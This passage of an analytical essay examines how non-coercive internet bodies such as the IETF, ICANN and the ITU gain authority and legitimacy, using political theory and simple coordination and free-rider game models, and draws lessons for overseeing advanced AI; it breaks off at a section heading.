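# Governing a transnational technology network without coercion: authority, legitimacy and lessons for AI

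## What non-coercive bodies do on the internet

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks that exchange traffic, run by organizations such as universities, phone companies, cloud providers and government departments. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports about 77,900 networks seen from one measuring point in January 2026, up from 72,800 four years earlier. The ISP Column (2025) gives a higher count of 83,739 for 8 May 2025, presumably because it includes networks that use only the newer kind of internet address.

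No world authority commands these networks, but they use common protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data), one system of names (such as example.org) and one system of numerical addresses. Interconnection is the ability of separately run networks to exchange traffic and use the same names and addresses. Fragmentation is the loss of interconnection, when one network splits into parts that no longer fully connect.

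Routing, the process of finding a path from one network to another, shows how little central control the internet has. Each network's routers announce the blocks of addresses they can reach to neighbouring routers. A neighbouring router compares each new path with those it already holds, and if the new one is better, it stores it and passes it on. Huston points out that every network has a slightly different routing table and that none is authoritative.

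The protocol also does not restrain a careless operator. A network can split its addresses into many small blocks and announce each separately. This may lower its own costs, but every other network then needs routers with enough memory for the longer list. Huston likens this to the tragedy of the commons and finds an extensive reliance on "enlightened self-interest", which is sometimes enough. Although no international body could have ordered it to, the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 such announcements on 1 November 2025 and had 23 left the next day.

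Several international bodies look after the internet's protocols, names and addresses, and some of them cannot force anyone to comply. It is not obvious whether this work counts as governing, or why anyone follows these bodies. Both questions matter beyond the internet because governments could give similar bodies the job of overseeing advanced AI.

A non-coercive body is an institution that can recommend, convene and publish but cannot punish those who don't follow its recommendations. Five kinds of body matter most on the internet, but only some of them are non-coercive.

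| Body | Who takes part | What it issues | What it can do to someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency | Member states, with one vote each; companies and other organisations as non-state "Sector Members" | Treaty regulations that bind states; thousands of non-binding Recommendations | Suspend a state's vote over unpaid dues or failure to ratify; enforcement of the regulations falls largely to member states |
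| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community of engineers | Any interested person, as an individual | Voluntary technical standards | Nothing |
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation | Businesses, engineers, civil society and individual users; governments mainly as advisers | Policies for the domain name system | Refuse a new top-level name; end a contract |
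| Regional address registries, one for each of five world regions | Mainly network operators | Blocks of addresses, network numbers, and policies for handing them out | Refuse or withdraw a registration under contract |
| Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting | Governments, companies, engineers and civil society | Discussion and, at most, recommendations | Nothing |

Neither the IGF nor the IETF can compel compliance, but they offer different things. *Cyberspace as an Example of Self-Organisation from a Network Perspective* (Hermes, 2021) describes the IGF as a platform for exchanging ideas, without decision-making power.

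The IETF offers documents that engineers can build from. In *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, Alvestrand (2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do something for those who want to do it, and says the IETF does not try to mandate or police its use. The IETF also states that it "in no way" controls or even patrols the internet. Its engineers have a stock reply for newcomers who expect enforcement, which Nottingham (2024) used as his title: *There Are No Standards Police*. He says that for every standard that succeeded like HTTP, the protocol of the web, hundreds of published standards have failed to catch on.

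ICANN is in a stronger position than the IGF, whose consent nobody needs, because ICANN holds contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names, and until 2016 it worked under United States oversight. Hermes recounts the case of ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run addresses ending in .xxx for adult material. ICANN agreed in principle in 2005, suspended the process in 2006 under pressure from certain governments, and rejected the application in 2007. The company could not open the business without ICANN's consent, and it was 2010 before an independent review panel found that ICANN had been wrong to listen to moral arguments.

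The regional registries also work by contract. An operator that breaks the terms can lose its registration, but the registry cannot itself stop other networks from carrying traffic to the addresses. According to *The IETF is not the ‘standards police’* (2021), published by APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, people in this community are used to answering complaints about address abuse with "we're not the routing police".

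Unlike the other bodies in this section, the ITU makes treaty law. Under its constitution, its regulations bind member states, and each state must impose them on the operators it authorises. But the union has little power over its members. A state whose arrears reach two years' dues loses its vote until the debt falls below that level. A signatory that has not ratified the treaty within two years also loses its vote, but keeps its other rights. Any state may leave on a year's notice. Member states also control disconnection. Each reserves the right to suspend international service, wholly or in part, provided that it immediately notifies the others. A rule can therefore be legally binding with very little force behind it, and states hold most of that force.

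Much of the ITU's output is not legally binding, including the Recommendations of its standards arm. The ITU says these are generally complied with because they are high quality and let networks connect across the world, but it gives no compliance figures to support this. It counts over 4,000 Recommendations in force, though its anniversary material puts the figure at over 6,000. Under the ITU's treaty text, operators "should comply" with the relevant Recommendations as far as practicable, but the Recommendations do not have the legal status of the treaty rules. They become compulsory where a state writes them into national law, and the state then imposes the penalty for ignoring them.

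The IETF and the IGF are fully non-coercive, the ITU is non-coercive in much of its standards work, and ICANN and the registries are not quite non-coercive. Companies' compliance with ICANN is weak evidence that recommendations work, because contracts require them to comply.

### Terms

Coercion means securing compliance by threatening or imposing a penalty, which on the internet includes disconnection. A recommendation is a guideline or standard that its addressees can ignore without legal penalty. Authority is the standing that leads others to defer to a body, which means following its judgement without being compelled to and without checking each decision themselves. Legitimacy is entitlement to that deference. People can misjudge that entitlement, so deserved legitimacy differs from perceived legitimacy, which is the belief that a body is legitimate. Legitimation is what a body and its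 supporters do to create or renew that belief.

Medical care illustrates all of these terms. A doctor who tells a patient to rest for a week is making a recommendation, because the patient can go to work the next day without being fined. A health officer who threatens a fine to keep an infectious patient at home is using coercion. The doctor has authority because most patients take the doctor's word without reading the medical literature. If patients believe the doctor is entitled to their trust, the doctor has perceived legitimacy. That legitimacy is deserved if the doctor is competent and honest. Patients may believe just as firmly in a quack, whose legitimacy is undeserved. Displaying a diploma and explaining the reasons for a treatment are both forms of legitimation.

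Web standards are an awkward case for the definition of coercion above. Nottingham observes that anyone who wants a web site has to make it work with browsers, and that browser makers mostly use standards documents to record what their browsers do. A site owner who ignores the standards loses visitors. The loss follows from incompatibility and nobody imposes it as a penalty, so it is not coercion by that definition, though the distinction may not comfort the owner much. If a registry cancelled the owner's address to force compliance, that would be coercion.

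### Three meanings of "govern"

Some of the disagreement about whether anyone governs the internet comes from the different meanings of "govern". To govern can mean to command, which is to give orders that others have a duty to obey, usually backed by a penalty. States govern the networks on their territory in this sense. The ITU does so only indirectly. Its radio rules bind states, which must turn them into national regulation before they reach an operator, according to a chapter on E-International Relations, a website for scholars of world politics.

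Governing can also mean coordinating, which is settling on one of several workable arrangements so that everyone's choices fit together. The IETF does this kind of governing. In a 2026 draft of its process rules, it describes the internet as autonomous networks that communicate "through voluntary adherence to open protocols". Coordination does not require a commander, but it still involves politics. The E-International Relations chapter gives the example of the American and Soviet spacecraft that docked in orbit in 1975. Each country's docking system had an inserting side and a receiving side, and neither country would accept the receiving role. They therefore developed a mechanism that could connect to a copy of itself, a technical specification that also settled a question of rank.

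Finally, governing can mean shaping what others decide, by choosing what they discuss, supplying them with facts or making an idea respectable. If the IGF governs at all, it governs in this way. This is the loosest of the meanings and would also cover a newspaper or a good textbook, so a claim that a body governs this way should identify a decision the body changed.

Hermes concludes that the IETF, ICANN and the IGF seem to govern efficiently, since the world accepts and implements their results. As a claim about coordination, this fits the protocols that everyone uses, but not the hundreds of standards that Nottingham says no one adopted. It hardly applies to the IGF, which produces no decisions to implement. The political scientist Thomas Biersteker is more cautious in his foreword to Radu's *Negotiating Internet Governance* (2019). He describes a patchwork of arrangements for different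 issues, with no clear hierarchy among them, and argues that its failings do not make the internet ungoverned or ungovernable.

### From the telegraph union to the internet

The ITU began with the telegraph. By the middle of the nineteenth century, telegraph lines linked the major towns of many countries, but at each border operators had to stop a message and translate it into the next country's system. On 17 May 1865 twenty states, most of them European, signed a convention in Paris. It set common tariffs in French francs, and its regulations required Morse code and the instruments for it, according to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*. Britain stayed out because private companies ran its telegraphs and the treaty needed the signatures of national authorities. The British were still expected to follow the terms in practice, presumably because they wanted their messages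 to arrive. Similar problems arose with radio. In 1902 a shore station in the United States refused a courtesy message from Prince Henry of Prussia to President Roosevelt because the ship's equipment was of a different type and nationality. By the ITU's account, that incident led to the radio convention of 1906. The union gained standing committees for technical standards in the 1920s, adopted its present name in 1932, and became an agency of the United Nations in 1947.

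The internet developed largely outside this system. It started in 1969 as ARPANET, a network of the US Defense Department, and the computer scientists who used it also decided how it should work. The IETF grew out of their discussions in 1986, and ICANN followed in 1998. States had negotiated over telephone lines and radio frequencies, but they never agreed by treaty on TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, as the E-International Relations chapter stresses. A United Nations summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, failed to agree on how the world should run the internet but led to the IGF, a forum for further discussion. At an ITU conference in Busan in 2014, Russia and other states pressed for more ITU control, but a coalition assembled by the United States defeated the proposals. Governments have since agreed new four-year priorities for the ITU, including AI standards,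 but the closing announcement left questions about its role in internet governance unresolved, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

### Four views

There are roughly four views on what non-coercive bodies can achieve. The political scientist Michael Zürn holds that a body that issues only requests can have real authority, as long as it keeps justifying them to followers who keep monitoring it. Others attribute the success of recommendations to the kind of problem they address, because when each party wants to do what the others do, an agreed choice holds without penalties. Sceptics reply that the consent is partly illusory, and that contracts, market power and governments apply pressure out of sight. Some who think about advanced AI argue that a body overseeing it would need binding powers, because each developer or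 state could gain by leaving precautions to the others.

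## The view that authority can rest on requests and repeated justification

Under many definitions of political authority, the IETF has none because it gives no orders. The sociologist Max Weber tied authority to commands that superiors issue and subordinates obey. The political scientist David Lake defines it similarly, saying that a governor commands the governed to change what they do and has the right to do so. Researchers who use this command model mostly study the few international bodies with strong legal powers, such as the United Nations Security Council and the International Criminal Court.

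The international lawyer Nico Krisch (2017), in *Liquid authority in global governance*, argues that the command model overlooks bodies that people follow without orders and overrates bodies whose formal powers few people recognise in practice. He prefers a deference model, already common in research on authority within countries, in which a body has authority if others defer to it, whether or not it can give orders. He follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in separating authority from both coercion and persuasion. For example, a network engineer who installs a new encryption protocol to avoid a fine has been coerced, and one who installs it after studying the design and finding it convincing has been persuaded. An engineer who installs it because the IETF published it is deferring.

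If authority means deference, it comes in degrees and several bodies can share it. Krisch calls authority "solid" when it stays in one place, as in a well-established state, and "liquid" when it keeps shifting among bodies, so that it is hard to say where decisions are made. In forestry, one of his examples of liquid authority, rival schemes certify timber from well-managed forests. Many producers, retailers and consumers follow a label because they see others following it, and each scheme's influence changes over time.

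Liquid authority can still be strong. Credit rating agencies compete constantly and depend on their reputation for expertise, but their ratings move markets and affect governments that want to borrow. A body's authority can also become fairly solid without legal powers. Krisch expects this mainly in technical fields where coordination creates few winners and losers, and he mentions the early technical unions and some modern standard-setting. The telegraph union and the IETF, in its work on the core protocols, seem to fit.

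### Reflexive authority

Krisch's account does not explain why anyone would defer to a body that cannot punish them. Zürn (2020) raises this puzzle in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, noting that international organisations are often tiny, while the states that follow them have enormous economic and military resources.

Zürn (2023), in *Authority in International Relations*, compares three explanations of why states accept authority. If authority is contracted, states accept it in exchange for a benefit. Lake, for example, says America's smaller allies accept its leadership in return for protection. Zürn objects that such states are keeping a bargain rather than deferring to the leader's better judgement. If authority is inscribed, states have learned to obey through socialisation. But many international bodies are younger than the states that follow them,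 and those states have ministries, parliaments and universities that can examine what the bodies ask.

Zürn's own explanation is reflexive authority, or "critical deference". The governments, companies or people that a body advises (its addressees) know that their own knowledge is limited and believe that the body knows more. They cannot investigate every question themselves. The body sends them what Zürn calls "requests to consider y" rather than commands to do x. Addressees usually follow a request without checking the judgement behind it, because checking would take too much effort. But they monitor the body's record, methods and reputation, and they can stop following it.

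Zürn illustrates this with climate models. Most people would believe a Nobel laureate's model without working through its equations, which would take a very long time, while others keep checking the laureate's credentials and the model's reputation. The laureate may also change what people want, since someone who hears the forecast might decide that getting richer matters less than they thought.

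His other example is a restaurant guide. A visitor to a strange town wants good food but cannot tell which restaurant serves it, so the visitor relies on a secondary reason, the guide's recommendation. The visitor feels no duty to the guide, can still decide afterwards that the meal was mediocre, and can buy a different guide after several bad meals. Zürn thinks states treat international organisations in roughly this way. In his view, they follow an organisation because it provides a good service, and any duty they feel is towards other states or their own country's reputation.

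This kind of authority covers only a particular task. In Zürn's example, a fitness instructor has authority over a chief executive's workout but not over the company.

Reflexive authority also depends on some agreement about what counts as knowing better. The political scientist Vincent Pouliot doubts that world politics has such a common standard. Zürn replies that those who receive requests constantly question them but rarely challenge the beliefs about knowledge behind them. His reply is more convincing for network engineering, where people can test whether a protocol works, than for genetically modified food. Zürn observes that opponents of the food tend to accept the safety studies but doubt that science gives proper weight to ethics and unforeseen risks. More studies would not resolve that doubt.

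Those who receive a body's requests also differ in how well they can monitor it. Zürn accepts that those without the means to check may come to follow it out of habit. *Recognition and liquid authority* (Sending, 2017) starts from the many actors who produce and sustain authority. Krisch takes this work to mean that existing hierarchies help set the terms on which anyone recognises an authority, and that an individual follower may be unable to challenge those terms. A large phone company can send engineers to examine a proposed standard, but a small island's only internet provider probably follows whatever the large companies have accepted.

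### Raz's service conception

Zürn takes part of his account from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify one person in submitting to another's will. His answer, the service conception, treats authority as a service to the people who follow it. Someone has justified authority over them if following that person's directions, rather than relying on their own judgement, would help them act better on the reasons they already have.

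For example, a patient with an infection already has reason to take the right dose of the right drug. If the patient would get the dose right more often by following a pharmacist than by guessing, the pharmacist has justified authority over the dose. That authority does not extend to the patient's choice of career. The pharmacist should also base the instruction on reasons that apply to the patient, such as recovering quickly, and not on a wish to clear old stock. The instruction should replace the patient's own guess. A patient who weighed the two against each other would sometimes follow the guess and lose much of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes such an instruction as a pre-emptive reason.

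Raz's account of authority only partly supports Zürn's. Krisch groups Raz with those who see authority as command, because Raz's authorities impose duties. Zürn keeps the idea that following a better-informed body can be rational, but drops the duty. Raz also asks when authority is justified, while Zürn asks why people accept it. A body can have perceived legitimacy that it doesn't deserve if its addressees monitor it badly and keep following it even though they would do better on their own.

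Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A gardener might grow better tomatoes by obeying an expert neighbour, but that does not seem to give the neighbour the right to give orders. The objection is weaker against Zürn's view than against Raz's, because a body that only makes requests does not claim a right to obedience.

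### The cycle of repeated legitimation

A national regulator can point to the law that created it. Black (2017), in *‘Says Who?’*, argues that transnational regulators without that legal base have to win acceptance directly from the people they regulate and from those on whose behalf they act. They must keep winning it because these groups and their demands change.

The process is a cycle. A body gives people reasons to trust it, and some of them follow its recommendations. They and others watch the results. The body then has to answer for those results, and its answer affects how many people follow the next recommendation.

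This cycle is hard to start. Black describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which regulators need legitimacy to be effective and need to be effective to gain legitimacy. A new standards body has no successful standards to show, and without them few companies will risk adopting its first one. It can borrow some credibility from an older body. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body that writes rules for company accounts, reorganised itself along the lines of its American counterpart. Black considers this a deliberate bid for legitimacy. Since 2001 almost 120 countries have required or permitted the use of the IASB's rules.

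Zürn identifies two processes that make authority last. In objectivation, people well beyond the original followers come to see the body's view as objective. This would happen to a restaurant guide if a whole town treated its stars as facts and thought anyone who disagreed was odd. In institutionalisation, a standing body is formally given the job of deciding or interpreting, as the guide would be if the town council appointed it to grade restaurants. Governments have done something similar with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for them.

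Both processes make it harder to refuse an authority's requests, and Zürn argues that this increases the need for justification. A successful body therefore has more to justify than an obscure one. Zürn also admits that reflexive authority can become indirectly coercive, for instance when lenders charge a country higher interest after a poor credit rating.

Bodies renew their legitimacy in several ways. Most of the examples below come from Black's study of the IASB, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets standards for thousands of products, and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs one of the rival timber labels.

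| Act | What it lets followers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open meetings and consultation | Who had a say | The FSC requires consultation on the local measures that certifiers use |
| Published reasons and interpretations | Whether the body treats like cases alike | ISO agreed in 2004 to issue interpretations of its quality-management standard and collect them in a database |
| Reviews | Whether earlier guidance worked | The FSC examined over 10,000 local measures between 2006 and 2009 and picked out 345 as the best candidates for general use |
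| Revised guidance | Whether the body learns from complaints | ISO revised the same quality-management standard in 2008 after extensive surveys of users |
| Fresh mandates | Whether members still want the body to do the job | ITU member states set its priorities for four years at a time |

A fresh mandate is especially useful when a body takes on new work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* points out that the purposes and terms of a founding treaty limit the authority of the body it creates. When the ITU moves into AI standards, explicit approval from its members answers the complaint that nobody asked it to do that work.

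### How bodies justify themselves

Zürn sorts the justifications that authorities give into four kinds: tradition, expertise and good results, the protection of rights, and participation by those affected. International bodies hardly ever appeal to tradition, and most rely on expertise. Krisch likewise expects bodies with liquid authority to emphasise the quality of their decision-makers more than their democratic credentials. Black's cases partly support this. All three bodies cite their independent expertise when they interpret their own rules, but they also cite their consensus procedures.

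In 2002 the Rainforest Foundation, a campaign group, published a study that criticised the FSC's certification as ineffective. The FSC disputed this, but it later acknowledged that its principles had spread faster than the training and guidance for certifiers. In 2008 it moved the job of interpreting its rules to a central office. Such a move can reassure outsiders, who want the label to mean the same thing everywhere, but alienate the many FSC members who value local control.

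As more countries used the IASB's rules, they and others demanded more openness and accountability from it. After the financial crisis, governments and banking supervisors also tried to gain more political control over its decisions. The IASB defended itself by emphasising its independence and technical skill.

Black's study is good evidence that such bodies work hard at legitimation, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because it tracks what the organisations did, not whether anyone's beliefs changed. Black also warns against generalising from three cases. None of the three is an organisation of governments, and respect for them accounts for only some of the pressure to follow their rules. For example, many governments require companies to use the IASB's rules, and timber firms that want to sell abroad may need the FSC's label.

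### Whether constant justification signals weakness

Arendt held that people recognise authority without question, so it needs neither force nor argument. On that view, a teacher who has to argue for every instruction has little authority left, and the same is true of an organisation that is always explaining itself.

Black's comparison lends this some support. ISO, the oldest and least contested of the three bodies, leaves most of its standards for others to interpret. The FSC, which has to compete with other labels, has developed increasingly elaborate procedures. But ISO may also leave interpretation to others because most of its standards are so specific that they need little of it.

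Zürn's view can reasonably be defended against Arendt, because justifying a body is different from justifying each of its decisions. Patients may defer to a doctor because of a diploma, but they would not be deferring if the doctor had to prove every diagnosis from first principles. The IASB's experience also suggests that demands for justification can be a sign of strength, since few people would demand accountability from a body that nobody followed. Krisch suspects that liquid authority attracts less public attention than solid authority because it is hard to see who is exercising it. If so, demands for justification should grow as a body becomes more established and visible, as they did at the IASB.

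The content of the justification may be a bigger problem than the need to repeat it. Zürn calls the usual appeal to expertise "bloodless". It gives people no sense of belonging, and it is easily overstretched when a body interferes deeply in their affairs. He also says that a body loses legitimacy when it applies its rules unevenly. Repeated justification therefore probably works best for bodies that ask little of people and apply their rules evenly.

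### Authority or only influence

If addressees can always refuse, a non-coercive body may have only influence. Voelsen and Schettler make this case against Zürn, Lake and others in *International political authority*. They argue that political authority rests on an explicit claim to a right to rule, and that when this claim is justified, people have a reason to comply whatever the content of the order. On their view, reflexive authority is just another form of power, and calling it authority removes a standard for criticising international organisations. Their example is the World Bank, which has considerable power but carefully avoids claiming political authority.

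Part of the dispute is about what "authority" means. Peters and Karlsson Schaffer, in *The Turn to Authority beyond States*, observe that scholars in this field rely on partly incompatible notions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe something. A doctor making a diagnosis has theoretical authority. The patient is free to reject the diagnosis, but few would say that the doctor therefore has no authority. The IETF's authority is closer to the doctor's than to a government's, though its judgements concern what engineers should do as well as what they should believe. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, defend a minimal definition of practical authority as normative authority that concerns action, which may leave room for the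 IETF's kind.

Voelsen and Schettler are right that none of this amounts to a right to rule. But deference differs from most influence, because the source of a recommendation matters as well as its content. The restaurant guide's reader goes to a restaurant because the guide recommends it, and would go elsewhere if the guide recommended another. If authority is the standing that leads others to defer, a body can have it without a right to rule. This definition also preserves the standard that Voelsen and Schettler want, since critics can say that the World Bank has authority and still ask whether it should.

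In practice, it is hard to tell deference from persuasion. Reed (2022), in *Cyberspace Institutions, Community and Legitimate Authority*, says that states assert authority, while transnational institutions can only claim it and depend on others to accept the claim. Whether a rule is binding may not determine whether people follow it. The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, cannot compel states, but most of them have drawn on its model law for electronic commerce. The copyright treaty of another United Nations body, the World Intellectual Property Organization, binds the states that join it, but many internet users still share protected material.

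But UNCITRAL's success is only weak evidence of deference. Reed thinks such a body's power to persuade depends partly on respect for the people who drafted its proposal and partly on how well the proposal works. A government whose lawyers studied the model law and liked it was persuaded by the law's merits rather than deferring to UNCITRAL. Reed also finds that these institutions have mostly succeeded in removing legal barriers to activities that states wanted, and have been poorly equipped to restrain harmful ones.

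Better evidence of deference would be followers changing course after a body changed its recommendation, before they had examined the reasons. Even then, they might have switched without trusting the body's judgement, because each expected the others to switch and wanted to stay compatible.

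## The view that recommendations work when they solve coordination problems

Several economists and political scientists argue that compliance with a recommendation depends mainly on the kind of problem it addresses, and less on respect for the body that issued it. On their view, a recommendation works when it addresses a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do what the others do. It tends to fail when it addresses a free-rider problem, in which all gain if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving the work to others.

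Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, drew this distinction for agreements between states. He argued that coordination agreements are self-enforcing and may need only a convention. Free-rider problems need what he called collaboration, with formal rules and ways to detect cheating. His *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article, gives examples of both. Western European countries could adopt a common railway gauge without policing. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided the coffee market, had extensive enforcement provisions because each member could gain by cheating.

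Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, similarly objected that scholars were treating the Prisoners' Dilemma as the model for all cooperation. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

### Focal points

A coordination problem can have several good solutions, so the parties need a way to settle on one. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how people do this without talking to each other. *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) quotes his example of a couple who lose each other in a department store and have not agreed where to meet. According to the American Economic Association, Schelling also asked his students how they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not arrange a time or place. Many chose noon at the clock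 in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such a solution a focal point because it stands out as the natural answer.

Two people can meet at Grand Central without thinking it is the best place, as long as each expects the other to go there and thinks the other expects the same of them. A published recommendation can create that kind of expectation. If the IETF wrote to each network privately instead, an engineer might find the advice sensible but would not know whether anyone else had received it.

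### Adopting a protocol

Suppose that a network gains 10x − 4 by adopting a new protocol, where x is the share of other networks that adopt it, and gains nothing by not adopting. The 10x is the benefit of having others to connect to, and the 4 is the cost of equipment and training. Adopting is therefore worthwhile only if x is above 0.4. A network that expects 30 per cent of the others to adopt would expect to lose 1 by joining them, while one that expects 50 per cent would expect to gain 1. Universal adoption is stable because each network gains 6 and would lose that by leaving. Universal non-adoption is also stable because the first network to adopt would lose 4.

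A trusted recommendation can move the networks from the bad outcome to the good one without changing anyone's costs, and the trust does not have to be complete. Suppose a network's operator thinks the others will either all follow the recommendation, with probability p, or all ignore it. The expected gain from adopting is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, so the operator should adopt if p is above 40 per cent. If the equipment cost 8 instead of 4, p would have to be above 80 per cent. A little-known body might therefore succeed in spreading a cheap protocol but not an expensive one.

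Stein calls this kind of situation an assurance game, because the parties agree on the best outcome and lack only assurance about each other. In his example of extradition, some states will hand over criminals on an informal promise of reciprocity, while others want a treaty first. He says the treaties "provide only assurances and nothing more".

Nottingham says that hundreds of standards never caught on. The game explains these failures too, because staying with the old protocol is also stable. But since the model fits both success and failure, it predicts little unless someone can measure the costs and expectations beforehand.

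### Filtering bad traffic

Now suppose that each of ten networks can filter bad traffic, such as messages with forged return addresses, before it reaches the others. Filtering leaves a network 4 units worse off and each of the other nine 1 unit better off. If all ten filter, each gains 9 from the others' filtering and loses 4 from its own, a net gain of 5. But a network that stops while the others continue gains 9. If only three others filter, a network gains 3 if it doesn't filter and loses 1 if it does. Whatever the others do, a network is 4 units better off if it doesn't filter, so none of them filters and they all miss the gain of 5.

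A recommendation to filter changes nothing here, even if every network trusts the body that issued it and expects the others to comply. That expectation makes the protocol worth adopting, but it gives a network no reason to filter, because the network can get the benefits of the others' filtering without filtering itself. Those who want binding powers over advanced AI think that safety precautions are like filtering in this respect.

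Stein puts the overuse of common resources in the same class. The internet's routing table seems to belong there too, because careless operators lengthen it and burden everyone else. Yet the US Department of Agriculture voluntarily cut its own announcements. Some operators may care about their reputation or about the internet as a whole. In the filtering example, such a motive would have to be worth more than 4 to each network.

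Networks that deal with each other repeatedly can also retaliate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in reply. The ten networks could likewise agree to filter every year until one of them stops, and then all stop for good. A network that stopped would gain 4 in the first year and lose 5 in every later year. It would do better to keep filtering if it valued a payoff a year away at more than four-ninths of the same payoff now.

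The other networks would have to notice that one had stopped filtering, and a non-coercive body could help by publishing who filters. The threat of retaliation is still coercion, though it comes from the other networks and not from the body. Stein doubts that states often meet the conditions for such cooperation, partly because they fear exploitation when the stakes are high. He also would not call it self-enforcing, since whoever stops cooperating is hurt by how the others respond and not by stopping itself.

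A body could also try to make filtering easier. If equipment makers followed a recommendation to switch filtering on by default, leaving it on might take a network less effort than turning it off.

### Choosing between rival standards

People who want to coordinate can still disagree about how. Suppose two camps of companies want a common standard but each prefers its own design, perhaps because it has already built the equipment. Their gains might look like this:

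| | Camp B uses standard A | Camp B uses standard B |
|---|---|---|
| **Camp A uses standard A** | A gains 3, B gains 2 | Neither gains |
| **Camp A uses standard B** | Neither gains | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

Once both camps use standard A, camp B has no reason to leave by itself, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. The standard holds without penalties, but camp B may still contest who chose it. As Stein points out, a party in this position openly threatens to leave, hoping the others will move to the outcome it prefers, and has no use for secret cheating.

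Even the losing camp has good reason to want the matter settled. Suppose the camps chose without consulting each other, and each picked its own standard three times in five, the rate at which neither could do better by changing its approach. They would end up with different standards 52 per cent of the time and gain an average of 1.2 each. Camp B would gain more than that under a body that always chose standard A.

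Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argues that conflicts of this kind, and not free-riding, have shaped the rules for global communications. States have mainly disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Both of the agreed standards in the table are on this frontier. Krasner attributes the results to states' interests and relative power. States made no common rules for radio broadcasting and satellite remote sensing, where power was very unequal and they did not agree on basic principles. They did make rules for the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone, and those rules changed as power shifted.

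In Krasner's account, powerful states can decide who takes part in the talks, move first, or use threats and promises to change what others stand to gain. Camp A could win the contest in the table just by moving first, as long as camp B believed that camp A would not change its mind. A forum post, *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, describes an everyday version, in which someone texts a friend "phone dying, meet at central park zoo" and then switches off their own phone so that the friend can't suggest anywhere else.

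Stein describes a similar case in shortwave radio. Countries could claim a free frequency by registering it, which worked well while there was plenty of room. As the number of countries grew and the band filled up, poorer countries demanded planned allocation in place of what Stein calls "coordination for the powerful". Each state had one vote in the ITU, so the richer countries could not completely ignore the poorer ones.

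Krasner's argument may apply less well to private standards bodies. *The New Global Rulers*, by Büthe and Mattli, also finds that standard-setting is highly political, but it finds that a country's influence depends on whether its standards organisations can supply information in time and speak with a single voice, rather than on its economic power. A small country whose engineers arrive early with an agreed position might therefore do better than a large one whose engineers still disagree.

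Fearon argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, because the parties bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Suppose camp B can accept standard A now, or hold out for one year in which neither camp gains anything and then give in if camp A has not. If the standard will last three years, holding out can at best break even, since camp B would gain 3 a year for two years instead of 2 a year for three. If the standard will last twenty years, holding out is worthwhile if camp B thinks the chance that camp A will give in is more than about 11 per cent. Snidal had suggested a similar effect but thought that the stability of coordination would usually outweigh it.

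Fearon also argues more broadly that sorting problems into coordination and free-riding is misleading, because most international agreements involve both. States first bargain over the terms and then have to stop each other from cheating. He allows that a few agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, may largely enforce themselves.

The internet's core protocols probably belong with those few, since a network that ignores them cannot exchange traffic. A security protocol is more mixed. Companies may fight over its design, adopt it because their partners have, and still skimp on the parts that mainly protect other people. The structure of the problem is therefore a better guide to particular parts of a recommendation than to a whole field such as internet security.

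### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF's procedure suits coordination problems. Since anyone can take part, a vote would favour whichever side brought more people. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the organisation is not supposed to work by majority rule, and that its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. The engineer Dave Clark made the idea famous in a 1992 talk by saying that the IETF believed in "rough consensus and running code".

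A group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. The chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a sense of each side's strength without a count. According to What the Spec's *How the IETF works*, the working-group rules don't require unanimity, and the chair judges whether the group has reached rough consensus.

Rough consensus depends on the arguments, so Resnick says that a proposal with a hundred people for it and five against might not have it, while one with five for and a hundred against might. The five opponents may have found a flaw that nobody has addressed, or the hundred opponents may be repeating an objection that the five supporters have already answered.

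Running code means software that works. Under the IETF's process rules, as amended in 2011, a specification can reach the top grade, "Internet Standard", only when at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use. The IETF therefore grants this grade after adoption, whereas a legislature passes a law first and expects compliance afterwards.

This procedure helps in two of the three situations above. When a group answers objections, the losing camp has less reason to contest the choice. Working software makes a protocol easier to adopt and shows that somebody has already adopted it, which raises other networks' estimates of x. Those networks then decide for themselves, as the IETF accepts when it describes a standard as being for those who want to use it. But neither consensus nor working software gives a network a reason to pay for filtering that benefits only others.

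The procedure also depends heavily on the people who run it. Resnick complains that many chairs have little experience leading large groups of volunteers and face polarised groups whose disputes keep returning. He says more and more people leave thinking that consensus has produced "horrible compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve". Chairs can find that consensus exists even when a majority disagrees, so they also need the majority's trust.

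### Whether legitimacy does any work

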